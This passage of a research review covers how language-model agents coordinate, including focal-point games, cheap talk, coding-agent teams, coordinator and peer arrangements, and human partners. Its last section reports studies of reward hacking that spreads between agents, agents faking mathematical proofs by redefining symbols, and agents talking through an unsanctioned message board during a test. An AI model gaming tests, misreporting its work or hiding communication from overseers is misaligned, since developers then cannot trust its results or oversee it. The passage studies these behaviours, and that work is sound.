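Once the agents choose differently, all three models predict that the partner will stay put, so the agents remain coordinated. Given these probabilities, the adaptive agent should lose about one round on average and score 70, which is what it scored in the experiment. With an order-0 partner, two of the three models are right from the start, so the expected score is about 73, close to the experimental result.

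The second rule, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the model with the fewest wrong predictions so far. It scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1. But two agents that used this rule scored 0 together, because they started with the same models, saw the same history, and so switched at the same time in every round. Two Hedge agents scored 64 to 68, because their random choices eventually differed.

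In the kitchen, the adaptive agents took 44 to 58 steps with partners of fixed order. Mu and colleagues also tested several kinds of agent, including some that did not use a language model, with a mixture of partners. The Follow-the-Leader agent averaged 48.1 steps, hardly better than the 49.1 of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Finally, they looked for conditions in which matching the partner's order matters less. They added a third option, C, so that two choices would fit any choice by the partner, and they raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its output more random. Agents choosing at random would average 50 in this game. Pairs with adjacent orders scored between 47 and 74, and the others between 35 and 66. When agents could see each other's last choice, pairs with orders 0 and 2 scored higher than pairs with orders 1 and 2.

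Mu and colleagues conclude that a partner's order matters most when each action has one clear best response and agents reliably choose it. This is plausible, but they changed both conditions at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

### Coordinating without messages

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models find the same focal points without communicating. They gave more than 20 models the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A player succeeds by giving the same answer as a partner. The main analysis covered seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

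The score was the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. When told only to pick an answer, models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. There, the models favoured options in the middle of a range, while people used a wider variety of cues, including cultural ones.

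Longer reasoning did not help the two GPT-oss models agree, and higher reasoning settings sometimes lowered agreement. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, although the researchers had shuffled the list. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' agreement to the human level or above in both sets of questions. A prompt asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect.

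This fits the evidence from people that a shared cue can matter more than further steps of reasoning. But the scores measure how often models agree with each other, so two models could match perfectly on an answer that few people would give.

### Cheap talk between models

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents play games of ten rounds. Half of the pairs could exchange one-sentence messages before each round, and the rest could not communicate. The agents ran on four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. They played the Stag Hunt and three other games, presented through stories about topics such as business, teams or international relations.

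The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all the games, this fell from 63.8 per cent without messages to 18.9 per cent with them. The effect in the Stag Hunt varied greatly from model to model:

| Model | Changed action, no messages | Changed action, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| Granite | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma | 16.7% | 11.5% |
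| Falcon | 25.1% | 24.6% |

Agents can be stable without coordinating, as when two hunters always hunt hare. But payoffs also rose, and the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

The agents needed little reassurance to hunt stag in this version of the Stag Hunt, so we can't conclude that messages reassured them as they reassure people in many Stag Hunt experiments. Two stag hunters get 5 each, and two hare hunters get 1 each. If only one agent hunts stag, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 3. Stag is therefore the better choice if the partner is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, compared with 7/8 in Aumann's version.

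Qwen and Granite also usually alternated between the two actions. Qwen changed its action 99.8 per cent of the time even in a game called Harmony, where one action is always better. Messages may have helped mainly by reducing this switching. Lorè and colleagues replayed the games with the partner's latest message replaced by unrelated text. That text still reduced Qwen's expected rate of switching by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the real message. For Falcon, the two had about the same effect.

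Messages made behaviour less stable in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, all of them with a social or team story. For example, Gemma became less stable in the Stag Hunt when the story was about a team.

### Does conversation help agents write code?

Real work is a harder test than these games, because teammates have to make many decisions that fit together. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave pairs of coding agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features.

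Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

Messages took up as much as 20 per cent of the agents' steps but made no significant difference to success. They did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when both agents change the same lines. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 51.5 per cent of other runs. But agents that agreed on who would edit which lines could still write code that did not work together. In one case, two agents divided the lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

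Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other acted as if that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent, the agents failed to exchange information or answer questions. The most common failure was therefore in first-order theory of mind, and an agent could have avoided it by using what its partner had said.

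*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and more ways of organising the work. Each of its 155 tasks also contains two requests. In 85 tasks, the obvious solutions to the two requests clash, though a single solution can satisfy both. In the other 70, the two pieces of code must connect through a shared interface. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks. Costs are based on the text the model reads and writes, weighted roughly by price, and are relative to one agent given both requests.

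| Arrangement | Success, clashing | Cost | Success, shared interface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Coordinator that delegates to two agents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One agent, then the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
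| At the same time, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| At the same time, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| At the same time, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| At the same time, with messages and both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Letting agents message each other recovered little of the success they lost by working at the same time. Across six combinations of open-weight models and coding software, messages raised average success on clashing requests from 19 per cent to between 24 and 27 per cent, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the cost of a single agent. Taking turns helped far more, because the second agent could see the first one's code. Giving each agent a second turn added cost without significantly improving success.

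Taking turns is slow, and Mediratta and colleagues point out that it becomes impractical with hundreds of developers. The second agent also overwrote the first one's work in 23 per cent of hand-offs with clashing requests. Showing agents the history of edits raised overwriting across both kinds of task from 15 to 30 per cent of hand-offs. When agents could see that someone else had written the code, they often treated it as a failed attempt at their own task.

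### One coordinator or several peers

Players settle the Battle of the Sexes much better when only one of them speaks, which suggests that a single coordinator might also help agents. In the table above, the coordinator does much better on clashing requests than peers who exchange messages, but this may be mainly because it sees both requests while each peer sees only its own. When both peers saw both requests, they did about as well as the coordinator, though at a higher cost.

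With the open-weight models, a coordinator succeeded with 46 per cent of clashing requests, compared with 24 per cent for peers that exchanged messages. But when requests only needed a shared interface, the coordinator succeeded with 59 per cent and the peers with 66 per cent. The coordinator cost 0.55 to 0.66 times as much as a single agent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two arrangements on a wider range of tasks. They used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. In a peer team, all the agents discussed the task with each other over several rounds, while agents in a centralised team communicated only with a coordinator. The table shows average success for five of the six kinds of task.

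| Task | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Neither kind of team was better overall, and the type of task mattered much more than the kind of team. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. But crafting an object in *Minecraft* takes a few steps in a fixed order. Teams split it into unnecessary jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages. Both kinds of team used nearly four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single agent.

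Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower success when a single agent could already complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold may change with newer models. The software tests used only 20 problems for each combination of model and team, so minor differences in those results mean little.

Coordinators did limit the spread of mistakes. An estimate from records of the agents' work found that coordination failures multiplied errors by a factor of 4.4 with a coordinator, 7.8 among peers, and 17.2 when agents worked separately and a program simply combined their answers. These figures measure extra work rather than failed tasks, and teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

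The evidence for named roles is weaker. Khatua and colleagues noticed that agents in successful runs sometimes divided the work into roles, and that this worked when both agents explicitly confirmed the split. But the agents chose to divide the work themselves, and those that could agree on roles may have been better at coordinating anyway. A proper test would assign roles to some teams and not others.

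### Human partners

Mu and colleagues' results suggest that an agent that always reasons to the same depth will work well with some people and badly with others. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a narrow corridor. If the robot expects the person to keep walking, it will step aside. If the person expects the same of the robot, both step aside, and they still block each other if they choose the same side of the corridor.

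This is an inference, because Mu and colleagues tested only artificial partners. It is reasonable because people's measured levels vary between games, so no fixed assumption can suit all of them. In the game with A and B, an agent with the wrong fixed order loses every round, while the adaptive agent loses about one. But people are less consistent than the artificial partners, so their order would be harder to estimate.

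It may not be possible to describe a person's behaviour by a single depth of reasoning. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared the conventions of human pairs with those of agents trained at successive levels of reasoning. In four categories, people resembled the agents at levels 2 and 3, and agents at higher levels differed little from these. In other categories, the human figures were higher than those of agents at any level. A cognitive-hierarchy model fitted to the data could not identify how deeply people reasoned.

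An agent can instead adapt to what a person does. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent called TALENTS, which infers its partner's strategy during play. In the study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents. People also rated TALENTS higher for trust and smooth teamwork than one of those agents, which was trained to respond well to a population of partners.

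This is good evidence for adapting to people, but not for estimating their order of theory of mind. A strategy can be as simple as always fetching the plates, and an agent can recognise it without considering what the person thinks of the agent.

People adapt too, and a team can fail when both partners adapt. Mu and colleagues' Follow-the-Leader agents each adapted well to a fixed partner, but two of them together scored nothing. *NestRL* (2026) argues that most research on human–AI teams ignores people's adaptation. Its agent reasons about how a partner reasons about it, up to a fixed limit, and achieved higher success rates than earlier methods in a version of *Overcooked* with several recipes.

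Aharon and colleagues compared models with people in a game that mixes cooperation and competition. Two players separately assign each of several disks on a board to one of them. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired GPT-oss models with choices that students had made in an earlier study:

| Model | Average payoff to the model | Average payoff to the person |
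|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

The larger model was a much better partner, although it earned no more for itself. Higher reasoning settings made no consistent difference to either payoff. Because the students had already chosen, the experiment does not show how people would react to the models.

### When agents learn to cheat from each other

Agents that coordinate well can also pursue a shared aim that their developers do not want. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

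When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which labelled each piece of code as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

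Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat, accepted or not, shows them how to pass the test. Neither explanation requires the agents to agree on a plan or reason about each other.

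Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and no work was labelled. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12 per cent at the end when they posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, a second message did help. Of 80 agents, 61 cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. But once the record included an accepted cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

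In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task had a faulty test that honest code could not pass. Agents can also start cheating without these conditions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

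In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR described agents that had communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a test. It is unclear how much the board itself changed their behaviour. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have reached the agents most ready to follow them.
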